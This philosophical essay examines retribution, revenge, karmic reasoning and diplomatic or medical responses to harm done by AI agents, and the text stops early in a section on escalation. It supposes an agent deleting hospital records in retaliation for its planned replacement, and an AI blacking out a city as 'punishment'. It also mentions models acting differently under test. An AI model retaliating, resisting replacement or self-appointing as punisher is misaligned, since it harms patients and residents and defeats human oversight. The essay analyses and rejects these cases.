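# Retribution, diplomacy and treatment as responses to harm caused by AI systems

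## What are the main ways of responding to harm, and how do they differ?

People can respond to harm by punishing the wrongdoer, striking back, negotiating, or finding and correcting the fault that caused it. Philosophers, lawyers, game theorists and safety investigators have long studied these responses, mostly as they apply to people or states. AI systems that act on their own can now harm people without anyone having ordered it, and writers on such harm draw on all of these traditions. One argument is that diplomacy and medicine are better models for AI than payback, which leaves too little room for proportion, misunderstanding and honest error.

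Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself once instructed. An employee tells it to "clear old files", and it deletes the hospital's appointment records, causing 400 patients to miss care. The instruction was ambiguous, and the agent's vendor had skipped a test.

### Retribution and revenge

Retributive justice is the view that culpable wrongdoers deserve punishment in proportion to their wrong. Culpability is how far one can hold a harm against the person who caused it, given what that person intended, knew and controlled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014), in its revision of November 2026, sets out three principles:

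1. People who culpably commit certain kinds of wrong, serious crimes above all, morally deserve proportionate punishment.
2. It is right, or good in itself, for a legitimate punisher to impose that punishment, whether or not any further benefit follows.
3. No one may punish without desert, or beyond what is proportional to the wrong.

Retributive justice forbids undeserved punishment. In the hospital case, this rules out punishing the employee if her instruction was an innocent slip, even though 400 patients suffered and even if a harsh penalty would make her colleagues more careful.

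The claim that deserved punishment is worth imposing for its own sake owes much of its appeal to intuition. In the encyclopedia entry's test case, a judge must sentence a convicted rapist who is now too ill to attack anyone again. The judge could send him to a pleasant tropical island and release staged footage of him in prison clothes, so that the public believes he is suffering and other offenders are still deterred. Many people feel this would be unjust, even though it would prevent as much crime as a real sentence. Critics reply that the feeling may be no better than a thirst for vengeance, so it matters whether retribution really differs from revenge.

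The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), drew five distinctions between them:

1. Retribution answers a wrong. Revenge may answer a mere injury or slight.
2. Retribution has an internal limit, which the seriousness of the wrong sets. Revenge need have none.
3. Revenge is personal: the avenger acts because of what someone did to him or his own. An agent of retribution needs no tie to the victim.
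4. Revenge involves pleasure in another's suffering. Retribution involves no particular emotion, or else pleasure at seeing justice done.
5. Whoever imposes retribution accepts general principles that would call for punishment in similar cases. An avenger accepts no such commitment.

The distinction between revenge and retribution is less clear than Nozick's list suggests. In *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, Rosebury (2009) calls Nozick "surely wrong" that revenge involves pleasure. A mother whose child has been murdered may kill the murderer because she cannot bear his continued existence, and feel no pleasure in it. Rosebury also points out that people ordinarily call even a pedantically proportionate exchange of injuries revenge. This does not refute Nozick, who said only that revenge *need* not have a limit, but it does mean that proportion alone does not make a response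 just.

In *Hello. My Name is Inigo Montoya*, MacLachlan describes revenge as a kind of forcible persuasion, in which the avenger tries to convince the target that he deserves what is happening to him. Such an avenger appeals to a wrong and to desert, much as a court does, which makes revenge harder to distinguish from retributive punishment. Kaufman goes further in *Revenge as the Dark Double of Retributive Punishment* (2016), arguing that the two are essentially continuous, so the real problem is whether anything justifies inflicting harm in response to wrongdoing. *Nozick's Revenge* (1995) remarks that most retributivists try hard to distance themselves from vengeance, whereas Nozick thought the analogy between the two was important.

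Defenders of retribution can accept most of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a desire for revenge may lead people to value retributive justice, but that the two still need separate moral evaluation. That seems right, because retribution requires a finding of fault and revenge does not, even if they share a motive. When the cause of a harm is unclear, this is the most important difference between them. Retaliation is harming someone because they harmed you, without a judge or any required inquiry into fault, and revenge is retaliation driven by resentment.

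### Karmic reasoning and tit-for-tat

Karma is a doctrine of several South Asian religions. In *Karma, Morality, and Evil*, Burley (2014) explains that the word refers to a morally significant action together with its power to bring about a fitting result for the person who acted, perhaps in a later life. Believers commonly see this as a law built into the universe, and many think it works without a supreme deity. Buddhist traditions often emphasize the intention behind the act, and a growing number of Hindus and Buddhists think karma works within a single lifetime. In the *Encyclopedia of Psychology and Religion*, Larson (2020) describes karma as automatic and "not a judgment of one's conduct".

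Karmic reasoning, which is narrower than the doctrine of karma, means treating a harm as something its victims deserved for earlier conduct, though no one has judged the case. It doesn't include a believer's efforts to live well for the sake of future consequences, and many people who reason this way have no religious connection to karma. Psychologists use the term "immanent justice reasoning" for a similar habit, in which people blame a misfortune on the victim's past misdeeds even where no causal link makes sense.

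Harvey and Callan (2014), in *Getting "Just Deserts" or Seeing the "Silver Lining"*, asked 268 people recruited online to read a news story about a swimming coach who was seriously injured by a falling tree in high winds. Some then learned that he was a valued member of the community, others that he was awaiting trial for sexually assaulting a 14-year-old boy. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average rating of how much he deserved the accident was 1.34 for the respected coach and 3.26 for the accused one. Ratings of whether his conduct as a coach had caused the accident differed much less, at 1.27 and 1.98. Few participants seem to have seriously believed that his alleged crime caused the accident, but they were much more willing to say he deserved it, even though he had not yet stood trial.

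Tit-for-tat comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It is usually studied in the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, a player can decide whether to cooperate based on past conduct.

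Tit-for-tat does this in the simplest way, by cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. If the other player defects in round three, tit-for-tat defects in round four, and it cooperates again as soon as the other player has done so. *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a page on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, draws three lessons from computer tournaments between such strategies. A good strategy should be "nice" (never the first to defect), "retaliatory" (less cooperative after a defection) and "forgiving" (not defecting forever over one offence).

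*The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* links the strategy to the old maxim of "an eye for an eye". Both match the response to the act, but tit-for-tat doesn't depend on what the other player deserves. It is based only on moves, so an accidental defection gets the same response as a deliberate one.

### Diplomacy and medicine

In a diplomatic response, the injured party states its grievance, hears the other side, limits its own measures and seeks terms that both sides can keep. These measures can be harsh. International law, for example, lets an injured state take countermeasures, which are steps against the wrongdoing state that would otherwise be unlawful. The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) require countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrong and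 the rights at stake. Under the articles, the purpose of a countermeasure is to bring the other state back to its obligations. The injured state must normally call for compliance and offer to negotiate first, and it must stop once the other side complies.

An older sense of retribution involved compensation. The 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on retributive justice cites the anthropologist Didier Fassin, who traces the word to a Latin root meaning to divide among tribes in return. When members of one tribe harmed members of another, they owed compensation, and paying it kept the peace. Restorative justice also aims to repair harm, by establishing who was harmed, what they need and who must make the repair.

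A medical response looks for the cause of a harm, contains the danger and corrects the fault, without asking who deserves to suffer. Hospitals already respond to their own mistakes this way. NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* covers unintended or unexpected events in healthcare that harmed patients or could have. Investigators involve the affected patients, families and staff, and look for several contributing factors because the framework treats methods that trace an incident to one cause as too simple. It explicitly excludes attempts to apportion blame or determine culpability.

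People can still ask about blame in the health service. The police may investigate a suspected crime, and an employer or professional regulator may consider whether someone is fit to practise. NHS England insists that such inquiries run entirely separately from the safety work. Some philosophers would extend the medical model much further and treat dangerous offenders much as we treat people in quarantine, which is a more radical proposal than learning from accidents.

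### The models side by side

| Response | Question it asks first | Facts it needs | What it does | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retributive justice | Did someone culpably do wrong? | The act, its gravity, and the wrongdoer's intention, knowledge and control | Condemns the act and imposes a proportionate hardship | When the wrongdoer has borne the deserved punishment |
| Retaliation | Who hurt me or mine? | Who caused the injury, or seems to have | Harms that party | When the injured party has had enough; it has no limit of its own |
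| Karmic reasoning | What did the victims do earlier? | Some past misconduct, which nobody has to prove | Explains the harm as deserved | It has no stopping point, since nobody is carrying it out |
| Tit-for-tat | What did the other side do last? | One move | Copies that move | When the other side cooperates |
| Diplomatic response | What is the grievance, and how does the other side see it? | Both accounts, both sides' interests, and whether each can keep a promise | Sets out a complaint, applies limited pressure and bargains | When both sides keep agreed terms |
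| Medical response | What caused the harm, and is it still going on? | Contributory factors and remaining dangers | Contains the danger and corrects the fault | When the danger has passed and the correction works |

Much of the disagreement is about the facts each response requires. Retributive justice requires the most knowledge of the wrongdoer's mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the main objections to it that courts have very limited access to such facts even when the defendant is human. Tit-for-tat requires almost no information, so whoever uses it can respond quickly but is also easily misled. A medical response can begin before anyone has settled who was at fault, but it leaves the wrong the vendor did by skipping the test for someone else to deal with.

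Four people who each followed one of these models would see the deleted records differently. A retaliator would ask who did this to the patients and what would hurt that party as much. He might settle on the agent, the vendor or the employee, since retaliation doesn't require him to find out who was at fault. A judge would ask whether the employee could have foreseen the deletion, and whether the vendor knew the risk it was taking when it skipped the test. If either was culpable, she would then ask how serious the wrong was and what punishment fits it.

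A diplomat would ask what the patients, the hospital and the vendor each want and how each understood the instruction, then what terms they could all keep to, such as compensation or a rule that the agent must seek confirmation before it deletes anything. A doctor would first ask whether the agent can still delete records and which of the 400 patients most urgently need to be seen. She would then ask how the vague wording and the missing test together caused the deletion, and what change would prevent another.

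### Three situations that people run together

In the hospital case as it stands, an AI system has done harm, and people may want to punish the system, its makers or its users, settle with them, or repair the software. A suitable target is hard to find because the system may be incapable of deserving anything, while the people involved may each be only slightly at fault.

Suppose instead that the agent had deleted the records because it found a message about its replacement. An AI system that retaliated against people in this way would count as misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers or users did not want, and the staff would first have to protect the hospital from it. But the retaliation might not be revenge. Revenge as Rosebury defines it must come from resentment, and a program could return harm for harm without resenting anything, because of its training or because someone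 had programmed it to play tit-for-tat. The danger to patients would be much the same either way, but the remedy might differ, since an apology or a concession could satisfy a system with a grievance and have no effect on one that merely follows a rule.

Suppose, finally, that after the agent's original mistake, a commentator wrote that the hospital deserved it for dismissing its clerks to save money. This is karmic reasoning, in which an onlooker treats an accident as deserved, although no one has retaliated against the hospital or put it on trial. The judgment also falls on the wrong people, because the patients who missed care had no part in the dismissals. The claim that humanity deserves whatever AI does to it applies the same reasoning on a larger scale. A good case for punishing a negligent vendor does not support that claim. Proof that an AI system had retaliated would not support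 it either, because retaliation does not show that the target deserved it.

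## Could harm done by AI be something humanity deserves?

People who think humanity would deserve to suffer from AI can point to how humans treat animals and AI systems, and to the fact that some humans knowingly build dangerous AI. Most writers who criticize this conduct don't say that anyone deserves to suffer for it, so people who make this karmic argument have to argue for that claim themselves.

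### The conduct behind the argument

In a passage on the quotation site Quotewise, the historian Yuval Noah Harari advises anyone wondering how superintelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary humans to look first at how humans treat less intelligent animals. He admits that the analogy is imperfect, but thinks it is the best model we can observe rather than imagine. The blog post *Talk to the Animals* (2017) quotes him as saying that people have begun to care about so-called lower life forms "perhaps because we are about to become one".

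*The real AI nightmare* (2024), an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, describes billions of animals in the United States held captive without their basic needs met. It warns that an AI system that did exactly what its programmers wanted, rather than revolting, would probably extend this cruelty and give sympathetic people fewer chances to step in and object.

A fairly strong argument starts with how we treat animals. We confine and kill them for food and shoes, and some people defend this on the grounds that animals are less intelligent. An AI system far more intelligent than us could apply the same reasoning to humans, and people who accept it for animals could hardly object.

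This argument exposes hypocrisy, and hypocrites may lose the right to complain, but that does not mean they deserve to suffer. If lower intelligence justifies such treatment, then people have not wronged the animals and there is nothing to punish. If it does not, then an AI system that treated people like livestock would be repeating the wrong.

*The Hypocrisy of "AI Alignment" Talk* (Mawhorter, 2025) argues that keeping sentient machines in permanent servitude so that humans can have easy lives would be slavery, and that programming them to want to serve would be just as bad. Mawhorter also says that nothing people now call AI is close to sentient, and he does not claim that a sentient machine would be entitled to revenge. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy guesses that people will treat sentient AI systems well if the systems seem human-like, and poorly if they seem more like animals.

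One could argue that a developer who believes a system might kill people, and releases it anyway, has accepted the danger and cannot complain if the harm occurs. It is hard to name anyone who defends this view, but some well-known figures come near it by accepting that machines might replace us. If Anyone Builds It's *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, a page by the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton asks whether it would be so bad if AI systems took over and killed everyone, given that humans succeeded earlier species. The page also cites a New York Times report that Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital life.

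In *After the Humans are Gone*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich writes that the best thing that could happen to humans and the rest of life on Earth would be for us to develop intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction.

These are claims about which future would be better, and they don't depend on guilt. A tenant whose house stands in the way of a new hospital may have to leave without having done anything wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the future would be better, because they think a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds.

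### A prediction and a verdict

The saying "we reap what we sow" can mean that mistreating others makes mistreatment in return more likely, or that the mistreatment would be just. If a man beats his dog for years and the dog bites a neighbor's child, anyone who knew the household could have predicted a bite, but the child did not deserve it.

The prediction about AI could come true in at least two ways. A system might respond in kind to bad treatment, which experiments could test. It might also learn from human writing and behavior that the strong may use the weak as they like. Open Philanthropy observes that current AI systems mostly reflect our inconsistent morals, which gives the second possibility some support.

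Harari's analogy could hold without either mechanism. An AI system might treat humans as humans treat animals simply because it was powerful and had little need of humans. Factory farming would then be evidence of how the powerful tend to behave but not a cause of the AI's behavior, and closing every factory farm might not make people safer. Someone who wants to act on the prediction therefore needs to know which mechanism would cause the harm.

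None of this affects whether humanity deserves the harm. Even solid proof that cruelty to animals makes AI systems dangerous would not show that the people who got hurt deserved it, though it would give people a reason to change their behavior. Someone may also deserve punishment without ever suffering for what they did, such as a swindler who dies rich and content.

Belief in karma links the claim that humanity deserves to be harmed by AI with the claim that it will be. *Variability and Belief in Karma* (2025) describes karma as the belief that good actions cause good things and bad actions cause bad things, "even when no physical connection is discernible". A believer therefore has a reason to expect harm that they think is deserved. Anyone else needs separate evidence for each claim.

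### Why misfortune looks deserved

Psychologists have found that many people infer from someone's misfortune that the person deserved it. Some of this research concerns the "belief in a just world", the idea that people generally get what they deserve. In Harvey and Callan's experiment, many participants leaned toward saying that the accused swimming coach deserved his accident, without seeming to believe that his alleged crime had caused it.

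According to *How strongly do moral character inferences predict forecasts of the future?* (2020), ample evidence suggests that people also reason backward, using someone's current misfortune to judge how likely that person is to have acted immorally in the past. The paper also states that belief in karma is common even among people with little or no exposure to karmic teachings, and that it correlates only moderately with belief in a just world.

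The same wish for a just world can work in a victim's favor. *Why and when suffering increases the perceived likelihood of fortuitous rewards* reports experiments in which participants saw people who had suffered more as more deserving of later rewards. Seeing them as more deserving was associated with a higher expectation that they would have good luck. But participants also saw these people as unluckier, which was associated with a lower expectation. The amount of suffering had no direct overall effect on how likely a reward seemed.

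None of these experiments concerned an AI disaster, so applying them to one is guesswork. If the pattern carries over, people who had just read about slaughterhouses might judge an AI disaster more deserved without thinking the slaughterhouses had caused it. That reaction would be poor evidence that the disaster was just.

### Testing the verdict

Suppose an AI system cuts off a city's electricity for a week and announces that this is punishment for the city's slaughterhouses. If the slaughterhouses really are cruel, is the blackout just?

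The blackout affects the owners of the slaughterhouses, but also infants, patients on ventilators, people who have never eaten meat, and hens in barns whose fans have stopped. Most adults in the city may share some guilt because they bought the meat, but they share it unequally, and the infants don't share it at all. Retributive justice forbids punishing those who don't deserve it, so the infants are enough to defeat the claim that the city as a whole deserved the blackout.

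The traditional doctrine of karma usually holds that people suffer for what they themselves have done. A believer can explain an infant's suffering by supposing that the infant did wrong in an earlier life. But someone who doesn't believe in rebirth and says that "humanity" deserves a blackout caused by AI is claiming that some people deserve to suffer for what others did.

Philosophers have debated whether even the stricter doctrine is just. In *Why Do Bad Things Happen to Good People?*, Carpenter (2021) describes the problem of evil as one of proportion. People are troubled that suffering is undeserved, as well as by how much of it there is. Karma offers an answer because it implies that the suffering is deserved. In *Karma, Rebirth, and the Problem of Evil*, Kaufman (2005) asked whether this answer would be morally satisfactory even if rebirth were real. He examined a deliberately simplified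 version of the doctrine as a complete explanation of human suffering, and concluded that it fails.

Monima Chadha and Nick Trakakis replied to Kaufman in 2007, in an article later published in Portuguese as *O Carma e o Problema do Mal* (2021). They think all his objections fail, and that he misreads karma by detaching it from its scriptures. Burley finds the second complaint somewhat misplaced, because Kaufman had said openly what he was criticizing. Three of the disputed points, on proportion, notice and the right to punish, are directly relevant to the blackout.

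Kaufman lists people who starve alongside their families, people who die under torture, and young children crippled for life in a car crash. It is hard to see what they could have done to deserve this much suffering. He also argues that it would be unfair to let many small wrongs accumulate and then answer them with one horrible punishment.

Chadha and Trakakis reply that such guilt is no harder to believe in than the brutality people have shown in the Holocaust or under Stalin and Pol Pot. In his answer to them, Kaufman (2007) finds it implausible that so many people could have been so evil. He also asks whether all the Africans seized by slavers had been worse in past lives than members of other races.

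Burley is surprised that Kaufman made this a question of numbers. Another reply, which Burley finds suggested in Kaufman's first article, is that some kinds of suffering could have no place in any system of justice. This reply seems better because it doesn't depend on how many wicked people have lived. The problem is worse for the argument about AI, which depends on there being a sufficient crime in this life. The same penalty cannot fit both a slaughterhouse owner and a schoolgirl who ate a sausage, however one measures deserved punishment.

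Conscientious parents and courts tell people what they are being punished for. Kaufman objects that karma gives the sufferer no such explanation, since hardly anyone claims to remember a past life. He adds that this makes karma look more like revenge than retribution, because a system that punished offenders without making sure they understood what they had done wrong would leave them no chance to repent.

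Chadha and Trakakis answer with the case of a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian, falls into a coma, and wakes with no memory of the crash. A reasonable court would still expect him to acknowledge what he did. They think it is enough for the sufferer to know in general terms that present suffering follows from past wrongs.

Unlike the victim of karma, however, the driver can dispute the evidence the court shows him, such as the wreck and the witness statements. The people in the blackout know the charge, because the AI system announced it, but they cannot answer it. If the worst slaughterhouse closed last year, or the system confused two cities with the same name, the system has no way to discover the mistake because it hears no reply.

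Kaufman imagines a terrorist deciding whether to bomb civilians. If karma works mechanically, the people he kills must have deserved to die, so he is no more to blame than an executioner. If he can kill people who do not deserve it, then undeserved suffering exists and karma does not explain all suffering.

Chadha and Trakakis think the terrorist can act freely and be guilty even if his victims get what they deserve, because it is not his role to punish them. They compare him to a guard, who may not shoot a condemned murderer while leading him to the execution chamber. Karma, on their account, is an impersonal process that works as inexorably as the laws of nature and doesn't need people to carry it out.

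Kaufman replies that this view gives a strange account of why the attacks of September 11, 2001, were wrong. It implies that the only problem was who carried out the punishment, not that innocent people died.

Both sides give reasons to reject the verdict on the blackout. If Chadha and Trakakis are right, a believer in karma can think the city earned its misfortune and still condemn the AI system, because nobody gave the system authority to punish. On Kaufman's view, calling the victims guilty already concedes too much. Kaufman's reply is more convincing, because the worst thing about the blackout is what it does to people who have done nothing to deserve it.

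Kaufman also worries that no event could count against a belief in karma. People can then use the belief to excuse oppression, and he cites its use in defending the Indian caste system. Chadha and Trakakis reply that someone might in principle confirm karma, for instance by reaching a higher state of consciousness. Kaufman accepts this but thinks it doesn't help anyone living now. Similarly, no event could count against the claim that humanity deserves the harm AI does, because human history contains so much wrongdoing that one could find a crime to match any disaster, whichever people it struck.

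The claim that harm done by AI is deserved is most plausible for individual builders who knew the danger, could have stopped and went ahead. If such a person's own reckless system ruined him, few would pity him. But the other people his system harms do not share his guilt. Yudkowsky and Soares write of humanity being "murdered by a few mad scientists", blaming a small group and treating everyone else as victims. Anyone who blames the builders in this way cannot also say that humanity in general deserved the harm.

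### Karma as believers understand it

The doctrine of karma also offers ways to prevent suffering, as Chadha and Trakakis point out, so it would be unfair to treat it as a religious name for revenge. They borrow a comparison with an archer who cannot call back an arrow he has already shot but still controls the one he is about to shoot and those in his quiver. The arrow already shot stands for past actions that have begun to take effect. The *Bhagavad Gita*, a Hindu scripture, describes paths of action, meditation, devotion and knowledge by which people can free themselves from the effects of past wrongs without waiting for punishment.

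Explaining misfortune may not be the main purpose of the doctrine of karma. *Theodicy is not the core of karma*, a post on the Indian Philosophy Blog, argues that modern readers have projected the question of why bad things happen to good people onto traditional Buddhist sources. Burley quotes a saying traditionally attributed to the Buddha that speculating about exactly how karma works itself out leads to madness or frustration.

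It also matters whose suffering a believer is explaining. Burley recounts an interview in which Lati Rimpoche, a Tibetan Buddhist teacher, said that the Jewish victims of the Nazis must have done something very bad in earlier lives, and said much the same of Tibetans who suffered under Chinese rule. Burley contrasts this with the memoir of Ani Pachen, a Tibetan nun whom the Chinese authorities imprisoned. While guards whipped her, she thought of her own past karma and hoped that the pain would clear away her sins. Elsewhere she prayed that her suffering would relieve that of others, and that her persecutors' sins would be cleared too.

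Pachen and Lati Rimpoche drew on the same doctrine, but Pachen applied it to herself and with compassion for others. After an AI disaster, a person could likewise ask what he had done to bring it about and resolve to do better. A commentator who tells the victims that humanity deserved it is closer to Lati Rimpoche. Many believers would also reject the idea that people may be indifferent to suffering because it is deserved. Burley quotes Christmas Humphreys, a prominent Western defender of Buddhism, who held that people who have caused their own suffering are still owed help.

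### Reasons to treat AI systems well

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tariq Ali and a co-author make a practical case for treating AI systems well that doesn't depend on karma. They begin with a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. The zombie might do a better job if you offered it a generous tip, so the tip could make sense even though the zombie would not enjoy the money.

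AI models learn from huge amounts of human writing, and some give better answers when a user flatters them or offers a tip. Ali and his co-author therefore propose "reciprocal shaping", treating a model in ways that lead it to behave less adversarially toward people. Developers would test which treatment has that effect, keep to it, monitor the results and adjust. Many Americans seem to support politeness toward AI without believing that it is conscious. In a YouGov survey of April 2025, 46% said that people should be polite to chatbots, while 10% said that current AI systems are conscious.

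The post acknowledges that the idea could fail. A model may have learned to sound pleased whether or not it is, as a fast-food employee says "my pleasure" to every customer. It may also behave differently when it detects a test, and what works on one model may not work on its successor. Threats have sometimes improved answers too, so the evidence for kindness is mixed. Good treatment also might not restrain a superintelligence that no longer needed anything from humans.

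Rewarding a system for good behavior could also teach it to behave badly until it gets a reward, which the post compares to a "protection racket". And if models learn from their training data that humans routinely promise tips and never pay, later offers may stop working, even sincere ones made as part of a bargain.

This practical case supports only treatment that improves results for people. If kindness to a model made no difference to its behavior, Ali and his co-author's reasoning would give no grounds for it. Mawhorter's moral argument would still apply if the model were sentient, because people would then owe it decent treatment for its own sake. Animals' suffering is likewise already reason enough to treat them better, whether or not any AI system learns from the example.

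## How much response is proportionate, and which kinds of payback have a limit?

Retributive justice forbids any punishment greater than the wrong deserves. Like-for-like retaliation also has a limit, but it depends on the size of the injury, regardless of how much the person who caused it was at fault. Revenge may go on until the avenger has had enough, so critics who say that payback leaves no room for proportion are right about revenge but wrong about retributive justice.

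Berman (2020) points out that philosophers who agree that punishment should be proportionate often mean different things by "proportionate". They disagree about what makes an offence serious, and about whether a punishment can be disproportionately lenient as well as harsh. Some think we can say how much punishment a crime deserves, while others think we can say only that it deserves more than some other crime.

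### An eye for an eye

The rule "an eye for an eye, a tooth for a tooth" appears in the biblical books of Exodus and Leviticus. Known as lex talionis, Latin for the law of retaliation, it requires a wrongdoer to suffer the same kind of harm that he inflicted. Augustine, a Christian bishop of the late Roman Empire, read the rule as a restraint, though people now quote it as a demand for harshness. In *Reply to Faustus the Manichaean*, he calls it "a covering to prevent the fire already kindled from spreading". He imagines a man who answers a single blow with his hands, his heels and any weapon he can find, and says the law limited such revenge by making the penalty correspond to the injury.

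The Code of Hammurabi is famous for lex talionis, or an eye for an eye. Schmid notes that two older Mesopotamian law codes, those of Ur-Nammu and Eshnunna, contain many more rules about compensation. Societies therefore did not simply progress from unlimited vengeance to an eye for an eye and then to payment, but Schmid also warns against just reversing that order.

Biblical law also made some allowance for error. According to *Blood Vengeance in Ancient Near Eastern Context*, the Torah let relatives avenge a murder but offered the killer sanctuary in a refuge city if the death was manslaughter. The family's loss was the same in both cases, so the permitted response depended on the killer's fault.

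Immanuel Kant gave lex talionis its best-known modern defence. *Is the Rothbardian Theory of Punishment Retributive?* (Dominiak, 2023) quotes at length a passage in which Kant calls it the only principle by which a court can definitely determine the kind and amount of a just penalty. He treats this penalty as a minimum as well as a maximum. He says that if the people of an island decided to dissolve their society and scatter around the world, they should first execute the last murderer in the prison.

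The main objection to the rule is that it often gives the wrong amount of punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality* points out that taking $10 from a thief who stole $10 seems too lenient, while repeatedly torturing a torturer seems too cruel. Kant proposed that a thief should lose all rights to property, which would leave him dependent on the state and close to a slave. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron suggested instead that a punishment should share some or all of the features that made the offence wrong. According to the encyclopedia, such a rule will probably be too vague to help or too specific to be plausible.

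If the hospital responded to the loss of its records by deleting the vendor's own appointment records, the penalty would resemble the offence but might do much less harm. A software company with a good backup might lose an afternoon's work, and it has no patients who would miss care.

### Ranking wrongs and setting the scale

Most contemporary retributivists reject lex talionis and look for another measure. Cardinal proportionality sets an absolute amount of punishment for a given crime. Ordinal proportionality requires only that more serious crimes receive more severe punishments and equally serious crimes receive equal ones.

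Ranking crimes by seriousness is easier than deciding how much to punish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research in which people from many backgrounds ranked thefts, assaults and frauds with surprising consistency. They could even distinguish between a theft from an open garage and one from a locked house. But a ranking does not determine how severe the punishments should be. A country could fine litterers $1 and murderers $100, or imprison litterers for 40 years and murderers for 60, and the order would be correct in both cases.

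Anchoring can fill this gap. A jurisdiction chooses punishments for a few crimes from within the range that seems reasonable, then places other crimes between them according to their seriousness. In *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, the penal theorist Andrew von Hirsch defends a version based on blame. He observes that a fine and a tax may take the same sum, but only the fine condemns the person who pays it. If two people commit equally serious crimes and one gets a longer sentence because he seems more likely to offend again, the court has condemned him more for conduct that was no worse. But whether a typical robber should serve two years or three is partly a matter of convention.

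If convention sets the anchors, a country could apparently choose very harsh ones and still call its punishments proportionate. Von Hirsch answers that punishment should appeal to people's sense of right and wrong, and that the hardship should give an extra reason to those the appeal does not fully persuade. As penalties rise, the threat comes to matter more than the appeal. This is a good reason for moderation if one shares his view of what punishment is for, but it would not persuade someone who only wants to deter crime.

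Husak lists other questions a full theory must answer, such as whether all crimes fit on a single scale and whether the severity of punishment should rise linearly with the seriousness of the crime. A court deciding how to punish a company for skipping a safety test on an AI agent would face the anchoring problem. It might compare the case to selling an untested medical device or to selling untested office software, and the two comparisons could lead to very different penalties.

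The principle of parsimony holds that, because punishment makes people suffer, a jurisdiction should set the anchors of its penalty scale as low as the rough limits of desert and its other legitimate aims allow. A merciful judge gives someone less than he deserves out of compassion, whereas parsimony lowers the scale that judges use to work out what people deserve.

Greg Roebuck and David Wood think retributivists should favor abolishing punishment because the right amount is so vague. In their view, anyone who punishes must first show that the punishment isn't too large, and nobody can show this with such rough anchors. The encyclopedia replies that the roughness leaves a range of acceptable punishments, so it is sensible to stay near the bottom of that range. This seems right for punishments in general, though it doesn't much help a defendant whose case is so unusual that people disagree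 about where the bottom is.

Adam Kolber raises a harder problem about jail time served before trial. If a court sentences someone to a year in prison and she has already spent six months in jail awaiting trial, she normally serves only six more. Most people think she is entitled to this credit, even though nobody meant those six months as punishment. If they count anyway, it is hard to explain why other suffering connected with the crime does not. An engineer whose company suspended her for six months while it investigated the deleted records could ask for the same credit. According to the encyclopedia, retributivists still "have work to do" on this.

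### Fault in the calculation

The seriousness of a wrong depends on how much harm it did or risked and on how culpable the wrongdoer was. The two are hard to combine. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked whether it is worse to destroy a city through negligence or to wound one policeman on purpose, which does far less harm but shows a worse will.

In Robert Nozick's formula, which Dominiak quotes, the punishment someone deserves equals r × H, where H is the magnitude of the wrong and r is the person's degree of responsibility for it, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

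These numbers are invented to show how the formula works. Suppose the deletion of the hospital's records has an H of 100, and three different people might have caused it, each with a different degree of responsibility.

| Who caused the deletion | r | Deserved punishment (r × H) | Like-for-like retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saboteur who wanted patients to miss care | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| A vendor that skipped a test although it knew there was some risk | 0.3 | 30 | 100 |
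| An employee whose instruction was an innocent slip | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The 400 patients lose the same care in every row, so a like-for-like retaliator returns 100 every time. The retributive answer changes with r, and honest error affects r. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who takes another person's computer while honestly and reasonably believing it to be his own. He had no right to take it, but he is not culpable. Someone who takes it because a villain has threatened to break his child's legs isn't culpable either.

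Dominiak finds the same contrast within legal theory. Strict liability is a legal standard that ignores culpability, so r is always 1 and the penalty equals the wrong. Dominiak thinks the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard seems to support this standard, and counts that as a reason to deny that Rothbard's theory of punishment is retributive, although Rothbard called it retributive.

Rothbard's theory limits punishment. A thief who steals $15,000 must return it and then lose at least another $15,000, which Rothbard called "two teeth" for a tooth. The victim can demand anything up to the maximum, accept a payment instead, or forgive the thief entirely. Dominiak objects that two people who committed identical crimes could then receive very different punishments because one happened to pick a forgiving victim, even though the victim's wishes don't change what the offender deserves.

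Nozick's formula can also be applied to Hart's question. If destroying the city has an H of 1,000,000 and the negligent person's r is only 0.05, the deserved punishment is 50,000. If wounding the policeman has an H of 10 and an r of 1, the deserved punishment is 10. The two punishments would be equal only if the negligent person's r were 0.00001. Anyone who thinks the deliberate attack is worse must therefore treat negligence as almost blameless or reject multiplying harm by fault.

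Retributivists disagree about both r and H. Some deny that negligence deserves any punishment, so even a very careless vendor would have an r of 0 if it never noticed the risk. They also dispute whether H should measure the harm someone caused or only the harm they risked. If only the risk matters, two vendors that skip the same test deserve the same punishment, even if only one vendor's agent ever deletes anything.

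A court can also get r wrong. If the vendor's true r is 0.3 and the court finds it to be 0.6, the vendor will suffer twice what it deserves. Under retributive justice, that mistake is an injustice, and the vendor can appeal with evidence about what it knew. Someone who retaliates like for like has no reason to look at that evidence, because it doesn't change the 100 he means to return.

### Why equal returns grow

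Even a person who sincerely tries to return no more than he received may fail. Shergill, Bays and colleagues tested this in *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003) using a very mild injury, a push on the finger.

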